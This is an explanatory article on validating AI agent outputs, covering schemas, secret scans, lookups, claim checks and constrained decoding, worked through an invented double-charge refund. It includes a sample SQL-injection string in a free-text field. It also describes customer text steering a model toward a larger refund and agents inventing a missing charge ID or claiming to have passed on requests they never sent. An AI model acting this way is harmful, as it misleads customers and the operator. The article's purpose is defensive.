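# Schema validation, message scanning and claim verification for AI agent outputs

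## What gets checked before an agent's output is used or sent

An output check is a test that an organisation runs on what its AI agent produces, before software acts on it or anyone outside the organisation reads it. Checks are needed because a language model can put every field of a refund request in the right place but get the amount wrong, or write a courteous email promising something that nobody at the company has agreed to do. Some checks are as simple as comparing two numbers. Others use a second language model to judge whether the company's own documents support a message. Most checks also make mistakes, and whether a check is worth having depends largely on how often it is wrong.

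### Agents, tool calls and messages

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and producing outputs for people or software. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots from the definition because in an agent the model decides which tool to use next and when the job is finished. The US standards institute NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems that can change "external state", meaning they can make persistent changes outside the agent system. Issuing a refund and sending an email are both changes of this kind.

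The model requests these changes rather than making them directly. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the steps in its guide *How tool use works*. A developer gives the model a list of tools and describes the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and a set of arguments in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The developer's program runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then calls another tool or finishes. Most checks on an agent's actions belong between the tool call and its execution. Calls to tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, have usually run by the time the developer's program sees them, so the program can't check them first.

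Structured output is agent output in a fixed, machine-readable form. A schema specifies that form's fields, types and allowed values. A tool call is one kind of structured output. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes another, a reply to the user that follows a schema so that an app can display its parts separately. For example, a maths tutor might show each step of a solution separately.

An outgoing message is any text the agent sends to someone outside the organisation. OpenAI's guide to agents lists sending emails and texts among an agent's ordinary tools, so an outgoing email is typically also a tool call, with fields for the recipient and the body. Schema validation can require the body to be text, but it can't establish whether that text is true.

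### Why a mistake is hard to take back

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agent actions by what it takes to undo them. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is exactly reversible, since the agent can delete it. A sent email is "compensable", meaning that nobody can unsend it but a correction can follow. A settled payment counts as irreversible. The paper also proves that a better planner or a stronger model cannot remove the overhead of undoing a compensable action. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so the paper's main contribution is the classification.

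Waghmare and Sufi (2026) take a stricter view of messages in *Can You Undo It?*. They treat the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored copy, because the readers have already seen it. Which view fits depends on what the message contains. A correction is usually enough for a wrong date, but it does nothing for a leaked password, and it may not release a company from a promise, since courts can hold companies to what their chatbots tell customers.

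Refunds are also hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi require three things for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. A refund fails the last two conditions because the company would have to charge the customer again, and the customer may have spent the money.

The same paper lists 536 real agent tools and labels 115 of them (21.5%) irreversible, which is more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. These are draft labels made with AI assistance. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The true share is uncertain, though the review gives more reason to raise the estimate than to lower it.

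Operators also can't count on being able to undo an agent's actions, so checking outputs beforehand is often the only easy option. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that the vast majority of the systems it covered had no way to return to a known-good state after taking an irreversible action based on a bad record.

### A refund record and an email

Take an invented electricity supplier that has charged a customer £84 twice. The customer complains, and the supplier's agent looks up the account and produces two things. One is a refund record, which the payment system will act on:

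```json
{
  "account_id": "A-20417",
  "charge_id": "CH-5593",
  "amount": 84.00,
  "currency": "GBP",
  "reason": "duplicate_charge"
}
```

The other is an email to the customer:

> We are sorry about the double charge. We have issued your refund of £84, and a colleague will call you tomorrow. Double charges are refundable for 12 months.
>
> INFO GET /v1/charges api_key=EXAMPLE-7f3a91c0

The last line comes from a log that the agent read while looking up the account, and the agent pasted it in by accident. It contains an API key, a secret string that one program uses to prove its identity to another. Anyone who has the key may be able to query the supplier's billing system.

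Agents that do this job are already on the market. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers new features in the customer-service product of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The faults are realistic too. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) contains six support-desk tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the connected tools can issue one. In another, the agent's reply is wrong if it says it has passed a request to the finance department when it has not.

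The table lists the checks in the order in which the supplier's two outputs would meet them.

| Check | Part of the example | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding: blocking text that would break the schema as the agent writes | The refund record, while the agent is writing it | Rules |
| Schema validation | The finished record: every field present, the amount a number, the currency on the allowed list | Rules |
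| Business rules and lookups | The values: whether this account shows two charges of £84, and whether the agent may refund that much | Rules and lookups |
| Scan for secrets and personal data | The pasted log line with the API key | Mostly rules, some models |
| Check for commitments | "A colleague will call you tomorrow" | A model, then a lookup |
| Prohibited content and required disclosures | The whole email, including anything missing from it, such as a notice that an AI wrote it | Both |
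| Claim verification | "We have issued your refund" and "refundable for 12 months" | A lookup for the refund, a model for the policy |

The checks on the record follow the order in AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*, which starts with constraints on the model's decoding because that layer is the most specific and uses the fewest resources. Schema validation comes next, then business rules such as a ceiling on amounts, and then logical conditions that are hard to express in a schema. For similar reasons, the secret scan comes first among the checks on the email. It is fast, and a message containing a live key must not be sent, even if the rest is accurate.

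The record goes before the email for a different reason. The sentence "We have issued your refund" is true only if the payment system has accepted the record, so the supplier needs the result of the refund call before it can check that sentence.

Where a check sits in the software matters as much as its order. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a toolkit with two kinds of guardrails, or automatic checks. Output guardrails run only on the agent that produces the final output, while tool guardrails run on the tools a developer attaches them to. Suppose the supplier's agent sends email through a tool and then finishes with a short note for the company's own records. An output guardrail would check the note but not the email. OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

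The secret could also leak in other ways. AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* recommends checking for credentials in replies to users, messages between agents, writes to memory and audit logs. If the supplier had masked the key in its log, the agent could not have pasted it.

### Rules and models

A deterministic check applies a written rule or looks up a value in a database, and it always gives the same result for the same input. A model-based check uses a trained model to judge the text. The model is either a small classifier built for one purpose or a general language model given instructions, and its result can change with the text's wording.

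The choice between them depends mostly on whether anyone can write the criterion as code. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gives a language model eight rules for judging a refund agent. One is to refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised. A line of ordinary code could compare the two numbers more reliably than any model. Another is to assert only what the agent's observations support, which requires a person or a model to read and understand the reply. Promises are also hard to check with code, because "A colleague will call you tomorrow", "expect to hear from us in the morning" and "I've asked the team to ring you" all commit the supplier to much the same thing, and no list of phrases will cover every version.

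There is a strong case for using a rule wherever one is possible. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues that operators should start with deterministic controls outside the agent, because an attacker can plant text that overrides a model's instructions. For example, a customer's message can lead a model to offer a larger refund, but it cannot change the result of comparing the amount with 84. AWS sells software for enforcing such rules, but the argument does not depend on the product.

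A deterministic check can still be inaccurate. A pattern that matches API keys may also match order numbers, and it will do so every time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested 847 pattern rules meant to catch harmful actions by coding agents. The rules flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but more than three quarters of the alerts were for harmless code, before any violation had happened.

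### Three measures of error

The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that a check catches. The false positive rate is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty. For a given kind of output, the first two describe the check, but precision also depends on how common faults are, which makes it easy to misjudge.

Suppose the supplier's agent writes 1,000 emails and 20 of them are faulty. A check with a detection rate of 80% catches 16 of the 20 and misses four. If its false positive rate is 10%, it also flags 98 of the 980 sound emails. That makes 114 flagged emails, of which 16 deserve it, for a precision of 14%. In general, with detection rate *d*, false positive rate *f* and a share *p* of faulty outputs,

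precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The sound emails outnumber the faulty ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on them can produce far more false alarms than true ones (the base-rate problem). If 200 of the 1,000 emails had been faulty, the same check would have produced 160 true alarms and 80 false ones, a precision of 67%.

By the same formula, cutting the false positive rate improves precision far more than raising the detection rate. Raising detection from 80% to 100% would lift precision only from 14% to 17%, while cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% would lift it to 62%. The higher detection rate might still matter more to the supplier if the four missed emails are the ones containing API keys, but it would do little to reduce the share of false alarms among the emails people have to review.

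Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, hides the problem. The check in the example judges 898 of every 1,000 emails correctly, while a check that never flags anything judges 980 correctly.

Published results need the same care, because many test sets contain far more faults than real traffic does. On a set where half the emails are faulty, the check above would have a precision of 89%. For this reason, Felicia and colleagues built their main test set with 8.1% harmful runs. At that rate, a monitor that detects 95.4% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 5.6% of the others has a precision of about 60%. If only 2% of runs were harmful, its precision would fall to about 26%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can predict unethical behaviour by other models, calculates precision at a base rate of 8%. Its thresholds, described in the paper as lenient, allow at most 25% of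 bad cases to be missed and require a precision of at least 70%. No model in the test balanced the two well enough for reliable use.

Whether 14% is tolerable depends on what happens after an email is flagged. If the agent rewrites the email, 98 needless rewrites do little harm. If a member of staff reads each flagged email, they read about seven to find one real fault, and the harm from a missed fault has to be serious enough to justify that effort. People also adapt to false alarms, usually for the worse. AWS warns in its security principles that reviewers who face too many approvals begin to approve by reflex, and in its guidance on agent outputs that overly broad filters lead teams to weaken them or switch them off.

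False alarms add up across checks, too. If five checks each wrongly flag 2% of sound emails, independently of one another, then 9.6% of sound emails will fail at least one check. The total is smaller when the checks tend to flag the same sound emails, but it is always at least as high as the highest false positive rate among the checks.

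## Validating a structured output against its schema

JSON Schema is a standard way to describe what a JSON document must contain. A schema is a JSON document built from keywords such as `type` and `required`. A program called a validator checks each output against it. JSON Schema (2020) defines the validation keywords as assertions, so an output is valid only if it satisfies every one that applies to it. *JSON Schema* (2026) is a draft of a later version from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

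### A schema for the refund record

The electricity supplier could describe its refund record like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "account_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{5}$"},
    "charge_id":  {"type": "string", "pattern": "^CH-[0-9]{4}$"},
    "amount":     {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 500},
    "currency":   {"enum": ["GBP", "EUR"]},
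    "reason":     {"enum": ["duplicate_charge", "meter_error", "goodwill"]}
  },
  "required": ["account_id", "charge_id", "amount", "currency", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Parsing comes first. The program tries to turn the agent's text into an object, and it fails if a brace is missing or if the agent has put a friendly sentence in front of the JSON. The validator then applies the keywords:

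- **Required fields.** All five must be present. Without `required`, an empty record would pass, because `properties` only constrains the fields that are there.
- **Types.** The amount must be a number and the two identifiers must be strings. The `pattern` keyword also fixes the shape of the identifiers, such as "A-" followed by five digits.
- **Allowed values.** The currency and the reason must come from fixed lists.
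- **Ranges.** The amount must be above zero and no more than 500. These keywords apply only to numbers, so if the schema left out `type`, the string "£9000" would pass.
- **Extra fields.** JSON Schema lets unknown fields through by default. Setting `additionalProperties` to false rejects them.

The supplier's original record passes every test. This one does not:

```json
{
  "account_id": "A-20417",
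  "charge_id": "CH-5593",
  "amount": "£84.00",
  "reason": "duplicate_charge",
  "approved_by": "billing team"
}
```

The wording of the errors depends on the validator, but they would look roughly like this:

```text
amount: '£84.00' is not of type 'number'
record: 'currency' is a required property
record: additional properties are not allowed ('approved_by' was unexpected)
```

Validators also differ in strictness. By default, Pydantic, a popular Python library, converts the string "84.00" to a number and ignores unknown fields. A developer who wants the stricter behaviour described above has to switch it on. The JSON Schema specification treats the `format` keyword mainly as an annotation, so a field marked as an email address may accept any string unless the developer configures the validator to enforce the format.

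### Sending the errors back to the model

When a record fails, the program can return the errors to the model and ask for another attempt. This is safe to repeat because the payment system has not yet received anything.

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested such a loop on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models answered general-knowledge and finance questions in three steps, each with its own schema, which Verma put in the prompt. When an answer failed validation, the program added it and a list of the validator's errors to the conversation, and allowed up to three retries. Of 2,896 first attempts, 75.7% were valid, and retries repaired 679 of the 704 failures.

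Those totals mostly reflect one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 475 of its first attempts because it wrapped its JSON in a code fence (the backticks that mark a block of code), although the prompt told it not to. Across the other eight models, about 91% of first attempts were valid, and retries repaired 228 of 229 failures.

The number of attempts varies in the same way. A run needed at least three, one per step. Haiku used 9.4 attempts for every run it completed, while the other models used between 3.1 and 3.8. A retry also takes more input than a first attempt because the model has to read its earlier answer and the errors as well as the original prompt. With recent models, though, retries can be rare. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that when models classified 250 findings without using tools, GPT-5.6 never needed a repair, Claude Sonnet 5 needed one and GLM-5.2 needed seven.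 Sonnet 5 also had two permanent failures.

#### What the error message should contain

A parsing error can hide other errors. When Verma removed the code fences from 681 failed answers, only 48% were valid. Most of the rest contained text too long for its field. The model had received a message about broken JSON that did not mention the length limit, so it used up a retry before receiving a message about the second fault. In all 24 cases where Haiku ran out of retries, the final error was an overlong field, and in 23 of them the model had received only one message about the limit. Verma recommends removing the fence, validating what is inside, and writing the retry message from that result. This makes sense, but Verma didn't test it.

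The error message should also include the fix. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) had a model repair faulty rules written in a formal language. The first repair succeeded in 5 of 10 runs when the message was only "expected ';'", and in all 10 when the message explained which separator to replace and what to use instead. The supplier's loop would probably work better with "amount must be a plain number such as 84.00, without a currency sign" than with the validator's own wording.

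The evidence that feedback helps is more mixed than this suggests. Verma's loop always included the errors, so the study doesn't show whether they helped more than retrying alone. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes a word game running on a phone-sized model, reports better compliance when the retry prompt gave the reason for the rejection. Even then, the model often repeated the rejected word unless the prompt ruled it out. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), by contrast, retrying without comment worked better for models searching a tree of nodes, because models that saw their invalid request tended to repeat it. Silent retries can only work if the model's output varies between attempts. At temperature zero, the setting that makes a model most predictable, the same prompt will usually produce the same mistake.

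#### When to stop

Handschuh and colleagues stop the retry loop after a fixed number of attempts, or earlier if the same error occurs twice in a row. The second condition saves money when a model is stuck. In Verma's study, GPT-4o-mini failed one run by breaking the same rule on its last three attempts, although each error message stated the required pattern.

Sometimes outputs fail validation because the schema's limits are too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed validation on 28 of 178 attempts, 18 of them because a text field was too long, usually by 10 or 15%. Verma then checked the same 178 answers against a schema with higher limits, and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. If the supplier's payment system can store 400 characters, a limit of 250 causes unnecessary retries.

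Retries can also lead the agent to invent values. Suppose the customer never said which charge was wrong, so the agent leaves out `charge_id`. After an error for the missing field, the agent may make up an ID, which will pass validation. The agent needs another valid way to respond, such as a separate output format for asking the customer a question.

### Valid records with wrong values

A refund record can pass validation and still be for money that the supplier doesn't owe. `CH-5593` matches the pattern whether or not such a charge exists. The schema also can't establish that the charge belongs to this customer, that the supplier collected it twice, or that nobody has refunded it already. Those facts are in the billing database, and the validator has only the record. The retry loop doesn't help, since a wrong but valid record produces no error to send back. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) says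 that for small models, retries help with invalid JSON but do not fix wrong answers in valid JSON.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and asked for a JSON record with the answer. The test has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on images of documents and 115 on recorded meetings. The models received the documents and meetings as text transcripts, so their ability to process images or audio didn't affect the scores. Human reviewers prepared the correct answers with help from a language model.

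The benchmark's schema compliance score is the share of answers that parse and pass validation. Value accuracy is the share of individual values that exactly match the correct ones, and any record that fails validation scores zero. Both scores are averages that give more weight to complex schemas. The table shows the model with the best value accuracy on each kind of source.

| Source | Best model | Schema compliance | Value accuracy |
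|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Document images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meetings | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

The more fields a record has, the more likely it is to contain an error. GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON for 99.9% of the Wikipedia questions and got 82.5% of the values right, but only 48.6% of its records were right in every field. Even if an agent filled in each of the refund record's five fields correctly 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, 23% of its records would contain at least one error.

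Many of the wrong values look reasonable. In one meeting, the participants said their target market was people aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded "25 to 35". When Singh and colleagues enforced the schema through constrained decoding with three models on the meetings, value accuracy changed by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

The scoring is strict, so these figures overstate the number of harmful errors. "First of December" counts as wrong if the answer key has "December 1st", and a list in the wrong order loses marks even when the order doesn't matter. With partial credit for matching words, GLM-4.7's score on text rises from 83.0% to 88.4% and Gemini's on meetings from 23.7% to 46.4%. The authors' company makes one of the ranked models, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall. Newer models may do better, and copying an amount from a short billing record is easier than finding one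 in an hour of conversation. But the benchmark shows that a high schema compliance rate is poor evidence that the values are right.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) found a similar gap in a task closer to refunds. Four models turned 300 restaurant orders into JSON for a program to carry out. With schema enforcement on, every record was valid. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81.3% of the orders exactly right and never accepted one it should have refused. The smallest, Gemma-2-2B, got 2.0% right and wrongly accepted 41.7% of all the orders, including satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Another model accepted a burger with pineapple, which wasn't on the menu. All four models are weak by current standards, so the rates are a poor guide to today's best agents, but a schema would have let the same mistakes through from any model.

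### Business rules and lookups

The next checks compare the values with each other and with the organisation's own data. A JSON Schema validator can't make most comparisons between fields, because it applies each part of a schema to its own part of the document and keeps no state between them. This makes validators simple to build. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, 2026), a recent draft of the standard, keeps the keyword `dependentRequired`, which can require an approver's name whenever a record contains an override code. The keyword can't require a refund to be no larger than the charge, so developers write rules like that in ordinary code.

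Cross-field rules catch records that contradict themselves, such as an invoice whose lines don't add up to its total. Models may be fairly good at avoiding such contradictions. In Verma's study, 2,875 answers were checked against four cross-field rules, for example that a stated count must equal the length of a list, and none broke them. However, the rules were simple, and the check excluded answers that had already failed another test. A consistent record can still describe a charge that never happened, so the supplier also needs lookups.

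| Condition | How the program tests it |
|---|---|
| The charge exists | Find `CH-5593` in the billing database |
| It belongs to this customer | Compare the charge's account with the account the customer signed in to |
| The supplier charged twice | Find a second completed payment for the same bill |
| Nobody has refunded it | Search the refund ledger for both payments |
| The amount is right | Add up what the customer paid, subtract what they owed, and compare the result with the record |

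For the second test, the program should get the account from the customer's login. The agent filled in `account_id`, so comparing the charge with that field alone would only show that two of the agent's values agree.

The last test recomputes the total. The customer paid £168 and owed £84, so the refund should be £84. If the program can calculate this, the supplier may not need the agent to provide an amount. The agent could name the charge and let the program fill in the figure, which removes one value the agent could get wrong. Handschuh and colleagues recommend a similar approach for messages, in which the model chooses which passage to show and the program inserts the passage's exact words and values.

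The fourth test can miss a duplicate refund if two agents handle the same complaint at once, because both may search the ledger, find no refund and issue one. To prevent this, the program has to check for an earlier refund and record the new one in a single database operation, or the database has to reject a second refund for the same charge.

A failed lookup calls for more caution than a failed schema check. An agent that mistyped the charge number can correct it, but if the program returns every failure and allows unlimited retries, the agent may try one charge after another until something passes. Li recommends refusing the transaction when a check fails, and asking the customer for clarification instead of repairing safety-critical fields automatically. In the design that Handschuh and colleagues call "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", the program returns the reason for a refusal to the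 model, and a step limit ends the task if the refusals continue.

Code checks catch only the problems their programmers anticipated. Handschuh and colleagues report results, which they did not rerun, from a hackathon project in which an agent processed 500 invented invoices, 300 of which it should not have paid. A small language model alone paid 178 of the 300, and code checks alone paid 89. A combined system, which paid only if both approved and treated a missing answer as a refusal, paid none. It also held back 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. An earlier test on fresh invoices, run before the team added more checks, is probably a better guide to performance on new cases. In that test, the code checks let through 174 of 600 bad invoices and the combined system let through 29. The model helped because some warning signs are in the text, such as an instruction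 in a payment note that staff should not call back.

### Valid strings are still untrusted

Suppose the supplier adds a `note` field to the refund record, with a maximum length of 200 characters. The agent writes the note from the customer's complaint, so a customer can influence what goes into it. This value would pass:

```json
"note": "Charged twice'); DELETE FROM refunds; --"
```

A note that contains a quotation mark followed by a database instruction can pass validation because it is a short string. If the receiving program pastes the note into a database command, the quotation mark can end the string early, and the database may run the rest as an instruction to delete every row in the refund table. The note could also contain code that runs in the browser of whoever opens it on an internal web page, or instructions to another agent that reads it.

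The defence is the same as for text typed in by a stranger. The program passes the note to the database as a separate value, never as part of a command, and converts special characters before showing it on a web page. Handschuh and colleagues require every system in their catalogue to treat model text as data and never run it unchecked. Fixed lists and strict patterns reduce the risk, since an attacker can't fit a command into a value like `CH-5593`. Free-text fields need the most care, and a record should have as few of them as possible.

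Some valid values can cause errors even when nobody is attacking the system. Mintlify, which hosts a copy of the JSON Schema notes, warns that a valid string may contain the nul character, which some programming languages treat as the end of the text. JSON also sets no limit on the precision of numbers, so two programs may round the same amount differently. A record might also contain `amount` twice, with different values. Some parsers keep the first and others the last, so the validator could approve £84 while the payment system pays £840. To avoid this, the program should pass on the parsed record it checked, not the agent's original text.

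### Checking an explanation through declared fields

Lookups can also cover part of a written message if the agent lists the evidence behind each statement in structured fields. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested this with explanations of credit card recommendations. A conventional program chose the best one to three cards for a household's spending and produced pieces of evidence with IDs, such as which card earned most on dining. A language model then wrote an explanation as a list of claims, giving each claim's type, the IDs of the evidence it relied on, and the entities and numbers it mentioned.

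Four tests, or gates, then compare these declarations with the evidence:

1. Every evidence ID must exist.
2. Every entity, such as a card or a spending category, must be on the list of allowed names.
3. Every number must match an allowed number exactly, character for character.
4. The claim must cite the right type of evidence. A comparison between cards, for instance, must cite a record of which card won a category.

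Only claims that pass all four gates reach the user. For example, a claim that a card beats `amex-gold` on dining by $691.60 fails the second gate because `amex-gold` isn't on the allowed list. The gates run without a language model, and checking 14 claims typically takes about nine millionths of a second.

Before any repair, 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims failed, along with 59.9% of Llama 3.3 70B's and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A claim could fail without being false. After one round of repair, at least 97% of each model's failing claims broke the fourth gate's rule. The rule seems reasonable, since a majority of three human raters agreed with 22 of 25 rejections under it. But the original prompt never told the models which evidence each claim type required, so they had to guess. Stating the rule in the prompt might have prevented many of the failures.

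To repair the list, the program sent the model up to ten specific errors and asked for a corrected version. The share of claims that passed, which Gupta calls the survival rate, rose for all three models, although Llama's small gain may have been due to chance. However, Llama and Sonnet ended up with fewer verified claims per explanation. The table gives the figures before and after repair. Dividing the verified claims by the survival rate gives the total number of claims per explanation.

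| Model | Survival rate | Verified claims per explanation | All claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 | 8.1 → 6.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 | 10.7 → 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 | 13.7 → 12.3 |

Both results can be true because the models wrote fewer claims the second time. Sonnet's total fell by about 10% and its verified claims by about 7%. Since the total fell faster, the verified share rose even though the user received fewer verified claims. The same happened with Llama, whose total fell by 19% and verified claims by 17%. GPT-4o-mini's small gain in verified claims could be chance.

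Gupta infers that the models dropped claims they couldn't support. The method may have added to the effect, because the program kept whichever list had fewer failing claims. This favors shorter lists, and an empty list would have no failures. After repair, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations contained no verified claim, so anyone using a filter like this should track how much gets through as well as the pass rate. A second round of repair did not clearly improve Sonnet's results.

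The gates check only what the model declares. In a separate sample of 25 claims, the three raters unanimously accepted four that the program had rejected, mainly because it treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. A better comparison of numbers would fix that. Wrongly accepted claims are harder to fix. The program passed a claim about "general purchases", a category that was not in the evidence, because the model had left the declaration fields empty, leaving the program nothing to compare. Catching this kind of error requires a checker that reads the sentence itself.

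## Constrained decoding and its effect on answer quality

Constrained decoding stops the model from writing broken records, while validation finds them after the model has written them. Constrained decoding can prevent errors such as a missing brace or an amount written as "£84.00", which avoids most retries, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes the answers worse.

### How token masking works

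A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as `{` or `GBP`. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs the model picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the pick:

1. Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into an automaton or a grammar, a set of rules that track the position in the record and determine what may follow.
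2. At each step, it works out which tokens keep a valid record possible.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is the masking.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one, and samples a token from them.

If *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for a permitted token *v*, and *Z* is the total probability of all permitted tokens, the new probability of *v* is *p*(*v*) / *Z*. The table shows four steps of the refund record, with invented probabilities. Real models may split the text differently.

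| Text just before | Model's probabilities | *Z* | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of reply) | code fence 0.60, `{` 0.30, `Here` 0.10 | 0.30 | `{` 1.00 |
| `"amount":` | `"£` 0.50, `84` 0.40, `48` 0.10 | 0.50 | `84` 0.80, `48` 0.20 |
| `"amount":84` | `.00` 0.90, ` pounds` 0.10 | 0.90 | `.00` 1.00 |
| `"currency":"` | `GBP` 0.90, `USD` 0.06, `EUR` 0.04 | 0.94 | `GBP` 0.96, `EUR` 0.04 |

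In the second row, the schema requires a number, so the mask removes the quotation mark. It keeps 84 and 48 because they are numbers, and each becomes twice as likely.

The time that constrained decoding adds depends on the library. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) timed two popular ones. Outlines, which turns the schema into a regular expression and then into a finite-state machine, took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema on average, depending on the model, and 19.5 seconds at worst. XGrammar, which compiles a grammar and marks the permitted tokens in a bitmask, took 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%.

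### What the providers guarantee

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer constrained decoding or an equivalent guarantee. In *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, Google promises adherence to the schema, but the example code in its documentation still validates the reply with Pydantic. This is sensible because the guarantees have exceptions.

The model may refuse the request, and a refusal need not follow the schema. A program can easily mistake it for a normal reply. When Claude refuses, Anthropic returns the usual success code and marks the refusal only in the `stop_reason` field. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the refusal has its own field, but the field that records why generation ended contains "stop", the same value as for a finished answer.

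The reply may also hit its token limit partway through the record, leaving it incomplete even though every token was permitted. Both companies report this in the response, and Anthropic recommends retrying with a higher limit.

Some providers don't support every schema feature. The supplier's schema caps refunds at 500. OpenAI supports this cap, but Anthropic rejects the schema with an error because its grammars can't enforce numerical ranges. Anthropic's helper libraries can rewrite the schema before sending it, but a later check has to enforce the cap. Anthropic doesn't support limits on text length either. Overlong text caused most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's validation failures in Verma's study, so constrained decoding would not have prevented them. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values from a fixed list. If the list contains "Meter error", the model may write "Meter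 Error", and nothing in the response will show that anything went wrong.

A developer can also mistakenly turn on OpenAI's older JSON mode, which guarantees only that the reply is valid JSON, so a record with the wrong fields can pass.

None of these guarantees ensures that the values are correct. OpenAI warns that a model may invent content to fill a schema that doesn't suit the input, much as a retry can lead the agent to make up a missing `charge_id`. OpenAI's interface requires every field to be present but lets a field accept `null`, so a schema can allow the agent to return `null` instead of inventing an ID.

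### Whether constraints harm reasoning

The concern that constrained decoding makes answers worse goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024), which found that models did worse when they reasoned inside a JSON record than when they reasoned in ordinary prose. One likely reason is that a model works out its answer in the text it writes. If it has to start with `"amount":`, it must give the figure before calculating it. The company dottxt, which develops Outlines, replied that the comparison was unfair.

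The order of the fields also matters because a `reason` field can only help if the model writes it before the answer. Castillo, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, ran 100 random schemas through Gemini and found that the fields always came out in alphabetical order, which puts `answer` before `reason`. Google has announced better handling of field order. OpenAI keeps the schema's order, while Anthropic puts required fields first, so an optional `reason` would follow a required `answer`.

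### The proof that masking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the mask is not to blame. Let *Y*\* be the correct answer, written as a sequence of *T* tokens. Without constraints, the model writes it with probability *P*(*Y*\*), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Masking divides each of those by the *Z* for its step, so the probability becomes

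*P*(*Y*\*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ), where the last factor belongs to step *T*.

Each *Z* is at most 1 because it is a sum of probabilities, so dividing by the *Z* values either leaves *P*(*Y*\*) unchanged or increases it. It increases whenever the mask removes a token that the model might have chosen on the way to the correct answer.

In the refund example, the correct tokens have a combined probability of 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 10%. The four values of *Z* multiply to about 0.13. If the model is certain of every other token in the record, masking raises the probability of the correct record from about 10% to 77%.

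The proof concerns random sampling, but the result also holds for software that always picks the most probable token. If each token of the correct answer was the most probable before masking, and the mask permits it, it remains the most probable afterward.

#### What the proof leaves open

A schema enforced during decoding must allow the correct answer. Suppose the supplier owes a customer £620 and the decoder enforces the cap of 500. The model may write "62", and because the mask then blocks the final zero, the result is a valid record for £62. It is safer to check limits like this after generation, when an ordinary validator would reject 620 with an error that someone could act on.

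The proof also holds fixed the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer. In practice, switching on a schema can change all three. Suppose that, without a mask, the model begins 90% of its replies with a short calculation and gets 90% of those right. It begins the other 10% with `{` and gets 60% of those right. If the supplier's program can find the record in either kind of reply, 87% of the replies are usable and correct. With the mask, every reply begins with `{`, and accuracy falls to 60%.

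This is consistent with the proof, under which any answer outside the required format is wrong. By that standard, only 6% of the unmasked replies were correct, and masking raised this to 60%. Whether constraints harm accuracy here depends on whether the program could have used the unmasked replies that were outside the format.

Masking also raises the probability of valid but wrong answers. In the refund example, the probability of a record for £48 in pounds rises from about 2% to 19%. Most failures without the mask would be broken records that a validator catches, but every failure with the mask is a valid record with a wrong value, which the validator does not catch.

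### Tests with the prompt held constant

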